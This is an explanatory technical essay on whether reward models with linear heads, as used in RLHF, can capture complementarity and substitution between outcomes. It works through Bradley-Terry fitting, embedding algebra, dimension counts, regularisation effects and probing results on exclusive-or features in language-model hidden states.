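# Can linear reward heads capture complementarity and substitution between outcomes?

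## Reward models, bundles and values that do not add

A reward model reads a text and gives it a single score, higher for texts that people tend to prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method best known from ChatGPT, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a language model then learns to write responses that score well. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, likens the reward model to the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning, because both supply the rewards. But the reward model is estimated from human choices, and training can pass its mistakes on to the language model.

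People usually care about several properties of a response, and two of them together may be worth more or less than the sum of their separate values. A left shoe, for example, is close to worthless without the right one. Most reward models that output a score end in a weighted sum, and whether that sum can capture such values depends on what goes into it.

### From text to score

The prompt $x$ and the response $y$ enter a pretrained language model, the backbone, as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token the network computes a long list of numbers, its hidden state. The usual reward model keeps only the last layer's hidden state at the last token, where the network has already processed everything before it. That list is the embedding of the text, $h(x,y)$. A linear head then multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results:

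$$s(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y) + b = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d + b$$

This design dates back to at least 2019, when *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* initialized its reward model as a random linear function of the language model's final embedding. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still describes a linear projection of the final hidden state as the typical architecture.

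Implementations differ in which part they train. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) froze the backbone's weights and trained only the head, which had 2,048 weights on a two-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, a model that reads images as well as text. They took the embedding from an intermediate layer and averaged it over the response, which worked better than using the last layer. *CRISP* (2026), which builds reward models for cultural propriety, trained the head and the entire backbone together. The difference matters a good deal for bundles, because training only the head can change how the embedding is weighted, while full training can also change the embedding itself.

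Some reward models have no such head. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) tests both models that output a score and "generative" models that write out a judgement on legal preferences. *CDRRM* (2026) says the field has shifted towards generative models because a bare score comes without reasons. Lambert still calls the scalar type, which is fitted as described next, the most common.

### Fitting the score to choices

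Annotators supply choices, not scores, so training needs a rule that connects the two. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. The log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference between their scores, or, written as a probability,

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(s(x,y_1) - s(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

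A gap of 0 makes the choice a coin flip, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 5 gives it more than 99%. For a comparison in which people chose $y_c$ and rejected $y_r$, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(s(x,y_c) - s(x,y_r)\big)$$

and training adjusts the weights to lower its average over all comparisons. Each comparison pulls on the weights in proportion to one minus the probability that the model already gives to the human choice. The pull therefore fades, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* notes, once the model is confident. One side effect is that the data pin down large gaps only loosely: gaps of 5 and 9 both predict near-unanimity.

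In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) give one set of assumptions that yields this rule. Each response has one true value, each annotator judges it by that value plus a personal bias, and the difference between an annotator's biases on two responses follows a logistic distribution. They also point out that in reward modelling a given response typically appears in only one comparison, whereas a public arena that ranks chatbots by votes had 1.7 million comparisons for 130 models, more than 26,000 per model. One comparison is too little to estimate a separate score for each response, so the model has to predict scores from embeddings. If the score is linear in the embedding, fitting the model reduces to logistic regression on the difference between two embeddings. The score of a bundle that no annotator saw then depends entirely on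 what its embedding has in common with those of texts that annotators compared.

Only the differences between scores matter, because adding 20 to every score does not change any predicted choice. Li and colleagues stress that this shift can be different for each prompt, so a score of 0.8 on one prompt cannot be compared with a score of 0.8 on another.

### The interaction between two outcomes

Let an outcome be any state of affairs, or any property of a response, that someone can value. A bundle is two or more outcomes that occur together and that people value as one option. Two outcomes A and B give four cases to value: neither, A alone, B alone, and both. The interaction between them is

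$$I(A,B) = v(AB) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\varnothing)$$

where $v(\varnothing)$ is the value of neither. Grouping the terms as $[v(AB)-v(B)] - [v(A)-v(\varnothing)]$ makes the meaning plainer: it is what A adds when B is present, minus what A adds when B is absent. Gentzkow (2006), in *Valuing New Goods in a Model with Complementarities*, uses the same double difference to study print and online newspapers. A positive interaction is complementarity, a negative one is substitution, and values with no interactions are additive.

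| Outcomes A and B | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left shoe, right shoe | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | +8 |
| Coffee, tea | 0 | 6 | 5 | 7 | −4 |
| Correct number, correct unit in a drug dose | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 | +6 |

A left shoe adds 1 for someone with no shoes and 9 for someone who already has the right one. Coffee adds 6 for someone with nothing to drink but only 2 for someone with a cup of tea. The third row is about a response. If the correct dose of a drug is 50 micrograms, "50 milligrams" has the right number and is a thousandfold overdose, while "20 micrograms" has the right unit and is still the wrong dose. (The values in that row are invented, and one could well argue that a confident half-right answer is worse than 1.)

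If we treat the shoe values as Bradley-Terry scores, they predict that 73% of people would choose one shoe over none and 99.99% would choose the pair over one shoe. An additive model that assigns each shoe a value of 1 would predict 73% for both choices.

Equivalently, let $a$ and $b$ be 1 when an outcome is present and 0 when it is absent. Then $v = v_0 + \alpha a + \beta b + \gamma ab$, where the coefficient $\gamma$ on the product is the interaction. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026), an economics paper about consumers who learn their own tastes, treats such products as additional goods with their own coefficients, which keeps the formula linear. So a weighted sum can contain an interaction as long as its inputs include the product or something like it.

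The term $v(\varnothing)$ must be kept for reward models, although it is often zero and so easy to drop. Chen and Gui (2026), in *A Tale of Two Monopolies*, describe a bundle of two goods as worth $k$ times the sum of its parts. The goods are perfect substitutes at $k = 1/2$, partial substitutes between 1/2 and 1, and complements above 1. This measure works when having nothing is worth zero to the buyer, and it gives $k = 5$ for the shoes and about 0.64 for the drinks. But a reward model has no natural zero. Adding 20 to each of the four shoe values makes them 20, 21, 21 and 30, which lowers $k$ to 0.71 and makes the shoes look like partial substitutes. The interaction is still 8 because the four shifts cancel, which they do only if all four responses answer the same prompt.

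A nonlinear change of scale causes a bigger problem than a shift. If the four values are 1, 2, 4 and 8, the interaction is +3. Their base-2 logarithms are 0, 1, 2 and 3, which are in the same order but have no interaction. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, describe the same problem in trials that test two treatments at once, where the absence of an interaction on one scale implies an interaction on another. A claim of complementarity therefore needs a stated scale, and for a Bradley-Terry model the obvious one is the log-odds of choice. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to order responses correctly to pick the best one, but a model that does this can still get every interaction wrong.

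Economists usually call two goods complements if a higher price for one lowers demand for the other, instead of defining them by values. Gentzkow shows that with two goods, and at most one unit of each, the sign of the double difference classifies them the same way. The properties of a response have no prices, so only the definition by values works here. With three or more outcomes, how two of them interact can depend on which others are present. *The Economics of Equilibrium with Indivisible Goods* (Jagadeesan and Teytelboym, 2024) gives an example in which coconuts complement apples only in combination with bananas.

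Philosophers have argued about the same structure since 1903, when G. E. Moore warned against assuming that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. Heathwood (2013) reviews the standard cases in *Organic Unities*, including malicious pleasure. Pleasure is good and suffering is bad, yet pleasure at another's suffering seems at least as bad as the suffering alone, which makes the interaction negative. A possible reply is that the parts were badly chosen, because "being pleased" has no value until we specify what the pleasure is about. On that view, the values may still add. The same reply can be made about the drug dose. If "states the correct quantity" counts as a single outcome, there is no longer a pair to interact. An interaction is always relative to a list of outcomes, so anyone who tests a reward model for one has to fix the list first.

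### More of the same, and rivalry between options

Diminishing value from additional units differs from substitution between outcomes, though the word "substitute" covers both. A third cup of coffee adds less than the second, just as a fourth worked example in a response can help less than the third. Jagadeesan and Teytelboym impose separate conditions on units of one good and on different goods, because cups of coffee can be substitutes for one another and still complement something else. Value can also diminish without any substitution between goods. If someone values $m$ cups of coffee and $n$ pairs of socks at $\sqrt{m} + \sqrt{n}$, each further cup or pair adds less than the one before, but the value a cup adds does not depend on the number of socks.

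Options can also compete to be chosen. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) imagine three messages that each guess a person's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". Half the people love dogs and half love cats. With equal scores, the many-option version of the Bradley-Terry rule gives "dog" a probability of one half when the only rival is "cat", but one third once "feline" is added. "Dog" should stay at one half, with "cat" and "feline" splitting the other half, because a synonym for "cat" gives dog lovers no reason to switch. "Cat" and "feline" take choices from each other, so in everyday speech they are substitutes. But the example has no bundle that combines them, so there is no interaction to measure.

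Gentzkow observes that many demand models in economics assume a consumer picks exactly one product, which makes all products perfect substitutes for that consumer regardless of the data. Preference data for reward models have the same form, since an annotator picks one of two responses. This makes the responses substitutes by design, but the outcomes within a single response need not be. Gentzkow avoids the assumption by making "both newspapers" an option with its own utility, and a response that has both outcomes is already such an option.

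### The question and its two readings

Suppose a prompt has four responses: one with neither outcome A nor outcome B, one with only A, one with only B, and one with both. If people's choices follow values with a non-zero interaction on the log-odds scale, can a reward model with a linear head give the four responses scores with the same interaction?

One reading of the question is whether any weights in the linear head can produce the right interaction from the four given embeddings. Algebra can settle this, and the answer depends on where the embedding places the bundle relative to its parts. If the backbone is trainable, the question also includes which embeddings training can reach.

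On the other reading, the question is what trained reward models do represent. Even if suitable weights exist, training may not find them, for instance because an additive score fits the comparisons just as well. Li and colleagues show this gap between what a head can represent and what it learns, although they did not test bundles. They trained two heads on the same frozen backbone, using disjoint halves of one set of altered image captions. The set was split by whether CLIP, a model that matches images with text, could detect the alteration. The heads reached similar accuracy on a general benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at judging hallucinations, which are descriptions of things that are not in the image. Both heads could have learned the same weights, but training on different comparisons made them reward different things.

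## What a linear head can and cannot represent

A head that is linear in the embedding need not be additive in the outcomes, and a short calculation shows when it is.

### The interaction as a weighted sum

Take one prompt and four responses to it, with neither outcome, only A, only B, and both. Write $\varphi(\varnothing)$, $\varphi(A)$, $\varphi(B)$ and $\varphi(AB)$ for their embeddings. The head gives each response the score $w \cdot \varphi + b$. Putting the four scores into the definition of the interaction gives

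$$s(AB) - s(A) - s(B) + s(\varnothing) = w \cdot \delta, \qquad \delta = \varphi(AB) - \varphi(A) - \varphi(B) + \varphi(\varnothing)$$

The constant $b$ cancels. The vector $\delta$ is the same double difference as the interaction, taken on embeddings instead of values.

If $\delta$ is zero, every choice of $w$ gives an interaction of zero. More preference data cannot change this while the backbone is frozen, because training the head does not change $\delta$. If $\delta$ is not zero, the weights $w = I\delta / \lVert\delta\rVert^2$ produce any chosen interaction $I$, positive or negative.

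Those weights may still assign the wrong values to the single outcomes. Let $u_A = \varphi(A) - \varphi(\varnothing)$ and $u_B = \varphi(B) - \varphi(\varnothing)$ be the changes in $\varphi$ that each outcome makes on its own. The head can match any four values, up to a constant added to all four, exactly when $u_A$, $u_B$ and $\delta$ are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the other two. If instead $\delta = p\,u_A + q\,u_B$, the interaction is fixed at $p$ times the value A adds alone plus $q$ times the value B adds alone.

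All this applies to the usual kind of reward model, with a linear head, which *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) calls an explicit reward model. It does not apply to implicit reward models, which compute the score from the probability that a language model assigns to the response.

### Four ways to embed a bundle

The simplest way to embed a bundle is to embed each outcome separately and add the vectors, with the zero vector for an empty bundle. Then $\varphi(AB) = \varphi(A) + \varphi(B)$, so $\delta = 0$ and the score is additive, however good the separate embeddings are. For example, if a backbone processes "a left shoe" and "a right shoe" in separate runs, the sum has no term for the pair, even if the backbone represents each shoe in great detail.

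Concatenation puts the two embeddings side by side, in a slot for A and a slot for B, and fills the slot of an absent outcome with a fixed blank vector $o$. The double difference is $[a;b] - [a;o] - [o;b] + [o;o]$, which is again zero. Concatenation preserves all the information in both embeddings, but combining it would take a multiplication across slots, which a weighted sum does not have. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) draws the same conclusion for inputs that list their components in separate slots. A linear head on such an input can only add one value per component, so it cannot even fit the training data on a task that depends on combinations.

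A nonlinear head could multiply coordinates itself. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) treats linear probes as the first level of a hierarchy of polynomials, whose second level adds products of pairs of coordinates. Heads with a hidden layer are another option, and *BaseReward* (2025) reports that a single linear layer did worst among the heads it compared.

Averaging the separate embeddings, so that $\varphi(AB)$ is halfway between $\varphi(A)$ and $\varphi(B)$, makes the bundle's score the average of the parts' scores for every pair and every $w$. The interaction is then $\delta = -\tfrac12(u_A + u_B)$, which is usually not zero but is completely determined by the separate scores. Every pair of good outcomes comes out as substitutes. Worse, adding a good outcome to a better one lowers the score.

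The table applies these rules to the shoes and drinks from the previous section, with weights that score each single item correctly.

| How the bundle is embedded | $\delta$ | Both shoes (true value 10) | Coffee and tea (true value 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of separate embeddings | 0 | 2 | 11 |
| Concatenation of separate embeddings | 0 | 2 | 11 |
| Average of separate embeddings | $-\tfrac12(u_A + u_B)$ | 1 | 5.5 |
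| One embedding of the joint text | depends on the backbone | 10 is possible | 7 is possible |

The last row is the usual case for reward models, because the backbone processes the whole response at once. In each layer of a transformer, attention gives a token a weighted average of vectors computed from other tokens, and a feed-forward network then applies a nonlinear function to the result. Suppose attention has brought two numbers to the last token, $a$ and $b$, where $a$ is 1 if outcome A is present and 0 otherwise, and $b$ is defined the same way for B. A single feed-forward unit that computes $\max(0, a + b - 1)$ then outputs 1 if both outcomes are present and 0 otherwise. This output equals the product $ab$, and a linear head can weight it once it is in the embedding.

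Transformers have trouble representing additive functions. In *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) prove that, apart from trivial cases, a transformer cannot score a text by adding up a fixed weight for each token. Attention weights sum to one, so a text that repeats one word three times yields the same average, and therefore the same score, as a text with the word once, whereas an additive score would triple. The proof ignores positional embeddings, which mark where each token stands, but the experiments used ordinary models that have them. The researchers trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on artificial texts whose true log-odds were a sum of word weights, then tested them on texts that repeated the word "perfect". The transformers' outputs stayed almost constant as the repetitions grew, while small fully connected networks learned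 the linear rule well.

This makes a non-zero $\delta$ the normal case for joint text, but it does not make $\delta$ the right one. The theorem is about tokens, and an outcome such as "states the correct unit" can depend on many tokens at once. There is also the question of which interactions attention produces most easily. Leemann and colleagues describe their trained classifiers fairly well with a model in which the score is a weighted average of token values. Take three tokens with equal weight in that model, a neutral one worth 0 and two good ones worth 6 each. The neutral token alone scores 0, adding one good token gives 3, and adding both gives 4, so the interaction is −2. An average leans towards substitution between good things, and it takes the feed-forward layers to produce a pair of shoes. (These were small classifiers, mostly of sentiment, so one shouldn't assume that large reward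 models lean the same way.)

A reward model that averages hidden states over the response need not treat outcomes additively, because the backbone computes each state after reading the preceding text. The state at "right shoe" can already reflect a left shoe mentioned before it. Li and colleagues used this kind of average in the work described earlier. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) joins such an average to the state at the end of the turn, using six layers of a frozen model. If the backbone had embedded each part separately, the state for one shoe could not reflect the other.

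The final hidden state is also a sum. Each attention and feed-forward block adds its output to a running total, so the score splits exactly into one contribution per block (setting aside a final normalisation). *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) splits the score of Skywork-Reward, a 32-layer reward model, into 65 contributions plus a constant. The split is over parts of the network, though, and each block's output is a nonlinear function of the text. Nadaf also replaced a block's output for the preferred response with its output for the other response and measured how much the score changed. The size of a block's contribution did not predict this change, with an average rank correlation of −0.256 on Skywork-Reward and −0.027 on a second model, ArmoRM.

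### Shoes and drinks as vectors

Suppose an embedding has one coordinate for each item: left shoe, right shoe, coffee and tea. The weights $(1, 1, 6, 5)$ give every single item its true value, but they give the pair of shoes 2 instead of 10 and the two drinks 11 instead of 7. The order within each set of four responses (neither item, either one, or both) is still correct, so comparing only shoes with shoes and drinks with drinks would not reveal the error. If one prompt allowed both bundles as answers, people would prefer the shoes, but the head would score the drinks higher.

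Now add a fifth coordinate that is 1 whenever a response contains a complete pair of either kind.

| Response | One shared product coordinate | Two product coordinates | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Left shoe | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |
| Right shoe | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |
| Both shoes | (1, 1, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0) | 10 |
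| Coffee | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 6 |
| Tea | (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | 5 |
| Coffee and tea | (0, 0, 1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1) | 7 |

With the shared coordinate, $\delta$ is $(0,0,0,0,1)$ for both the shoes and the drinks. The fifth weight is therefore the interaction for both pairs, but it would have to be +8 for the shoes and −4 for the drinks. If the other weights stay as they were, the least-squares fit is +2, which values the shoes at 4 and the drinks at 13. Both values are wrong, even though $\delta$ is non-zero for both pairs.

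With two product coordinates, the weights $(1, 1, 6, 5, 8, -4)$ reproduce all seven values. Other coordinates also work if the two $\delta$ vectors point in different directions, but the size of the weights depends on how different those directions are. Suppose the last two entries of $\delta$ are $(1, 0)$ for the shoes and $(1, 0.1)$ for the drinks. The correct weights on those entries are then 8 and −120, because the 0.1 difference in the second entry must produce the gap of 12 between the interactions.

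### Exclusive-or

Additive scores got the order right within the shoes and within the drinks, but they cannot get it right when people want one outcome or the other but not both (exclusive-or). For example, a response might tell a patient who should take one tablet a day to take it in the morning (A) or in the evening (B). Either instruction works alone, giving both doubles the dose, and giving neither leaves the patient without instructions. In the simplest version, A alone and B alone are each worth 1 and the other two cases are worth 0, so the interaction is −2.

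With two coordinates, $(a, b)$, every linear score satisfies

$$s(A) + s(B) = s(AB) + s(\varnothing)$$

People prefer each response on the left side of the equation to each response on the right, so the left side would have to be larger to match their preferences. A linear head on these two coordinates can get at most two of the four comparisons right, whatever its weights. For instance, if A alone scores higher than the response with no instruction, the equation implies that B alone scores lower than the response with both instructions. More data therefore can't raise the head's accuracy on these comparisons above 50%.

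Adding the product $ab$ as a third coordinate solves the problem. The embeddings become $(0,0,0)$, $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(1,1,1)$, and the weights $(1, 1, -2)$ give 0, 1, 1 and 0 as required.

### Telling responses apart

The two-coordinate embedding failed even though it gives all four tablet responses different vectors. A linear head therefore needs more than distinct vectors, but recent theory has concentrated on this weaker requirement. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) starts from the observation that any head, linear or not, must give the same score to two responses with the same $\varphi$. The embedding thus determines which responses a reward model can score differently.

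Their example has three responses with features $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, which we can read as A alone, B alone and the bundle. Annotators as a group prefer A to B, B to the bundle, and the bundle to A, each with probability 2/3. If the embedding keeps only the first feature, A and the bundle have the same embedding, so every head must predict that annotators prefer the bundle to A with probability 1/2 instead of 2/3. If the embedding keeps both features, the three responses are distinct, but no scores can reproduce the preferences because they are cyclic.

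In such a circle, the interaction has no definite value. The bundle is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ above A when the two are compared directly, but $2\ln 2 \approx 1.39$ below A when they are compared through B. An estimate of the interaction would therefore shift by about 2.08 depending on which comparison is used, and richer embeddings cannot change that.

Dong and colleagues turn the example into an exact formula that splits a reward model's loss above the minimum possible into two parts. The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as identical, and the agreement cost measures how far the model's predictions are from the preferences that the embedding preserves. A finer embedding reduces the embedding loss but can raise the agreement cost by revealing more circular preferences. In their experiments on artificial preferences and on datasets that include joke ratings and sushi rankings,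 the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

Those experiments scored each group of indistinguishable responses independently, as an unrestricted head could. A linear head can't always do this. In the tablet example with two coordinates, its predictions are wrong even though the embedding loss is zero and the preferences contain no cycles. The formula still holds, but it counts this error as agreement cost, along with any error from disagreement among annotators. A high agreement cost in a model with a linear head may therefore mean that people's preferences are inconsistent, or that they are consistent but value outcomes together differently from the sum of their separate values.

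### How many interactions fit

The condition for two pairs extends to any number of pairs. Suppose there are $m$ outcomes, which form $m(m-1)/2$ pairs, and let $D$ be the matrix whose rows are the $\delta$ vectors of all the pairs. A head with weights $w$ produces the interactions $Dw$. Each possible list of target interactions has a $w$ that matches it exactly when the rows of $D$ are linearly independent, meaning that the rank of $D$ equals the number of pairs. The embedding must therefore have at least $m(m-1)/2$ dimensions, because $D$ has one column per dimension and its rank cannot exceed its number of columns.

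A hundred outcomes have 4,950 pairs, but Skywork-Reward's embedding has only 4,096 dimensions, so a linear head on it cannot fit every possible set of pairwise interactions. Whatever the weights are, the interactions will satisfy at least 854 independent equations like "the interaction of the shoes equals that of the drinks" in the shared-coordinate example. If the head must also match the value of each outcome alone, it needs at least 5,050 dimensions, and 4,096 are enough for at most 90 outcomes.

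In economics, *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* treats the product of two goods as an additional good in a linear utility. With $m$ original goods and all pairwise products, the utility has $m + m(m-1)/2$ terms, which is again 5,050 for a hundred goods. The same approach works for preference data. Sun and colleagues trace the linear form of the Bradley-Terry model to a 1973 paper by Springall, who predicted scores from known characteristics of the options. The product of two characteristics can be added as another characteristic without changing the method.

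An economist gives each pair of goods its own product column, which guarantees the rank condition as long as the data contain enough varied bundles. A reward model relies on whatever combinations pretraining left in the embedding, which may have one direction for many pairs and none for others. In both cases, a product term can't vary independently of the goods in it, since "both shoes" is 1 only in a bundle that has both shoes. Data on every good alone, with none together, therefore provide no information about the interactions.

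The shortfall of 854 is a worst case in one respect, because it assumes arbitrary interactions. Even if the 4,950 targets were random and unrelated, the best weights on a full-rank embedding would reproduce about 83% of their total squared size on average (4,096 divided by 4,950). Real interactions are surely less random. Most pairs of outcomes probably interact weakly, and pairs that interact for the same reason, such as shoes and gloves, can share a direction without any loss.

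In other respects, the count underestimates the dimensions needed. The head uses the same weight vector for every prompt, but two outcomes may interact differently when a doctor asks than when a child does. Interactions can also involve more than two outcomes. If every subset of the outcomes can have its own value, as in the earlier example where coconuts complement apples only alongside bananas, then 12 outcomes need 4,095 dimensions.

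### Fitting the data and predicting new bundles

Having enough dimensions makes it easy to fit the bundles in the training data, but the head may still value other bundles incorrectly. For example, suppose the head uses the shoe embedding with a product coordinate and is trained only on comparisons between nothing, a left shoe and a right shoe. The product coordinate is 0 in all three, so training never changes its weight. If that weight starts at 0, the pair gets a score of 2, the same as in an additive model, even though the embedding can represent the interaction and the head fits its training data.

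Lippl and Stachenfeld prove a general result of this kind. They consider a linear head on a fixed embedding in which the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. If the embedding is nonlinear enough, the head can fit any values for the pairs it trains on:

$$f(z_1, z_2) = f_1(z_1) + f_2(z_2) + f_{12}(z_1, z_2)$$

For a pair missing from the training data, however, the last term is zero and the score is the sum of one contribution from each component. This is because gradient descent from zero only adds multiples of the training embeddings to the weights, so the weights contain nothing specific to a combination that training left out. With three or more components, what the head learned about a smaller combination also applies to new bundles that contain it. For example, what it learned about coffee with tea from bundles that also had milk still affects the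 score when the third item is sugar.

A head's predictions can also show an interaction that the target doesn't have. In one of Lippl and Stachenfeld's examples, each component has a value from −4 to 4, the target is the sum, and the training data contain only pairs with at least one zero. The head learns those pairs perfectly, but for every new pair it predicts the same fraction of the true sum. Their formula gives a fraction of two thirds for the embedding they use as an illustration, so a pair with components worth 2 and 4 scores 4 instead of 6. Anyone measuring interactions would read this as substitution of −2. The error arises because part of what the head learned from "2 with 0" is tied to that particular combination instead of to the 2. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak. It gets worse the more strongly the embedding encodes combinations, so the property that allows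 a head to represent interactions also makes it worse at predicting plain sums.

The theorem assumes that no two pairs are alike unless they share a component. In a language model's embedding, "left glove and right glove" probably resembles "left shoe and right shoe", and that gives the head something to generalise from. Suppose the single outcomes use other directions, and the head has learned the interaction of 8 from shoes alone, with the smallest weights that do the job. The interaction it then predicts for another pair is

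$$8 \cdot \frac{\delta_{\text{shoes}} \cdot \delta_{\text{pair}}}{\lVert \delta_{\text{shoes}} \rVert^2}$$

If $\delta$ is $(1, 0)$ for shoes and $(0.9, 0.4)$ for gloves, the prediction for gloves is a sensible 7.2. If $\delta$ is $(0.5, -0.8)$ for coffee and tea, the prediction is +4, but the true value is −4. This transfer helps when pairs with similar $\delta$ vectors also have similar values. Lippl and Stachenfeld found that their additive account predicted the behaviour of image networks trained on pairs of digits or objects, but they left large language models to future work.

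### Faint directions and regularisation

A linear head can also underestimate an interaction that is present in both the embedding and the training data. Training usually includes regularisation, often a penalty on the squared size of the weights, which reduces how much the head uses any direction that needs a large weight.

Suppose the product coordinate for the shoes is not 1 but some small number $\varepsilon$. The head then needs a weight of $8/\varepsilon$ to produce an interaction of 8. To keep the algebra simple, hold the other weights at their correct values and fit scores directly by least squares, with $n$ observations of the pair and a penalty of $\lambda$ times the squared weight. Minimising $n(8 - \varepsilon w)^2 + \lambda w^2$ gives a fitted interaction of

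$$\varepsilon w = 8 \cdot \frac{n\varepsilon^2}{n\varepsilon^2 + \lambda}$$

| Size of the product coordinate, $\varepsilon$ | Weight needed for an interaction of 8 | Fitted interaction with $n = 100$, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7.92 |
| 0.1 | 80 | 4.00 |
| 0.01 | 800 | 0.08 |

In the last row, the embedding contains the product exactly, but the head ends up practically additive. The result depends on $n\varepsilon^2$, so a bundle that is rare in the data has the same problem as one that the embedding encodes faintly, because in both cases the coordinate varies little across the training set. With choices instead of scores, the Bradley-Terry loss should make this problem worse for large interactions, because near-unanimous choices provide little information about the exact size of a gap.

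Stopping training early has a similar effect even without a penalty. Razin and colleagues show that training on one response changes the scores of others mainly according to how similar their hidden states are. For a linear head on a frozen backbone, one gradient step on a comparison between a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$ changes the interaction in proportion to $\delta \cdot (\varphi(y_c) - \varphi(y_r))$. If people choose the pair of shoes over the left shoe alone, this product is $\varepsilon^2$, while the corresponding factor for the weight on "right shoe" is 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this first step raises the weight on "right shoe" a hundred times as much as it raises the interaction, and only other comparisons can correct this.

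Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give a guarantee for this setting with the same gap. They assume the true reward is linear in a known, fixed embedding with $d$ dimensions, and they fit the weights to $n$ comparisons without a penalty. With high probability, the error in the weights is at most on the order of $\sqrt{d/n}$, but the error in each direction is weighted by how much the embeddings of compared responses differ along it. The bound doesn't limit the error in a direction where they don't differ, so if $\delta$ points that way, the estimated interaction could be anything.

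Zhu and colleagues also construct cases in which always picking the response with the highest estimated score stays clearly worse than optimal, however much data there is. Their remedy, pessimism, lowers the scores of responses that the data cover poorly. This is sensible for an unusual bundle of outcomes, but the lower score would look exactly like substitution between them.

How faint an interaction is also depends on the coordinates of the hidden states. Lee and Kondor prove that if two language models give identical outputs, then under mild conditions an invertible linear map plus a shift takes the final hidden states of one to those of the other. The shift cancels in $\delta$, and an invertible linear map cannot turn a non-zero vector into zero or make independent vectors dependent. So a linear head could represent the same interactions on either model. But $\delta$ can be larger relative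 to everything else in one model than in the other, because the map can stretch some directions and shrink others. Two heads trained on the same comparisons with the same penalty could therefore learn different interactions, even though the underlying language models give identical outputs.

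## Whether pretrained embeddings encode combinations

With a frozen backbone, a linear head can only use the interactions that pretraining left in the embedding. These depend on the size and direction of $\delta$, the double difference of embeddings, in real models. Researchers look for such interactions with probes, small models trained on frozen embeddings to predict a property of the text. A linear probe has the same form as a linear head, so if it can detect a combination of two outcomes from an embedding, a linear head on the same embedding can reward that combination.

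### Exclusive-or as a test

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind suggested that when a language model encodes two features linearly, it often encodes their exclusive-or linearly too, even if the model has no obvious use for it. In January 2024, Sam Marks set out to refute this, but after testing it concluded that Shah was right.

Exclusive-or is a good test of $\delta$ because additive scores cannot produce it, as the tablets example showed. If a linear probe separates texts with exactly one of A and B from all the others, $\delta$ cannot be zero. When there are many texts of each kind, $\delta$ computed from their average embeddings cannot be zero either.

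Marks took true and false statements about where cities are, together with their negations, and put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. Every input to LLaMA-2-13B had three yes-or-no features: whether Alice was speaking, whether the statement contained "not", and whether it was true. Marks trained logistic regression on the 5,120 numbers in the layer-14 hidden state at the final full stop, using 80% of the statements for training and the rest for testing. In every case, a linear probe could classify the exclusive-or of two features perfectly or almost perfectly. This included "Alice is speaking or the statement is negated, but not both", a combination with no obvious use in a language model.

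In a variation, Marks subtracted the average embedding of the negated statements from each negated statement's embedding, and did the same for the plain statements. After this, no linear probe could detect whether a statement contained "not", but a probe could still read the exclusive-or of "Alice" and "not". The algebra predicts this because each average is added once and subtracted once in $\delta$, so it cancels.

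On an exclusive-or task with four equally common cases, the accuracy to beat is 75%, not 50%, because an additive probe can get three of the cases right by detecting "A or B". In one early attempt to replicate the result, using a different model and product reviews instead of cities, probes read each feature with more than 90% accuracy but never exceeded 75% on their exclusive-or, so the effect may not be universal.

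The original data also had too few statements for their dimensions. With about 2,400 training statements in 5,120 dimensions, a linear probe could fit any labels. The training and test statements were also not independent. Some of Marks's probes for truth scored well below 50% on the test set, probably because a city name that appeared in true statements in training appeared in false ones in testing. The low scores disappeared when Marks repeated the work on 10,000 generated passages that ended in "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed".

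### Why the combinations are there

Marks first tested whether any large network would produce such combinations by chance, by shuffling the weights of LLaMA-2-13B within each parameter and probing again. Marks took the results as evidence against this. Critics replied that a shuffled network has no good representations to combine. In one small experiment, random networks did make exclusive-ors readable when their inputs encoded the features cleanly.

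Another explanation is interference. Suppose the same attention head moves information about both A and B to the last token. Its attention weights sum to one, so when it attends to B, it attends less to A. The vector for A therefore changes slightly when B is present, and this change is $\delta$. On this account, interactions in the embedding are a side effect of using the same components for many computations, and may have nothing to do with what A and B mean together.

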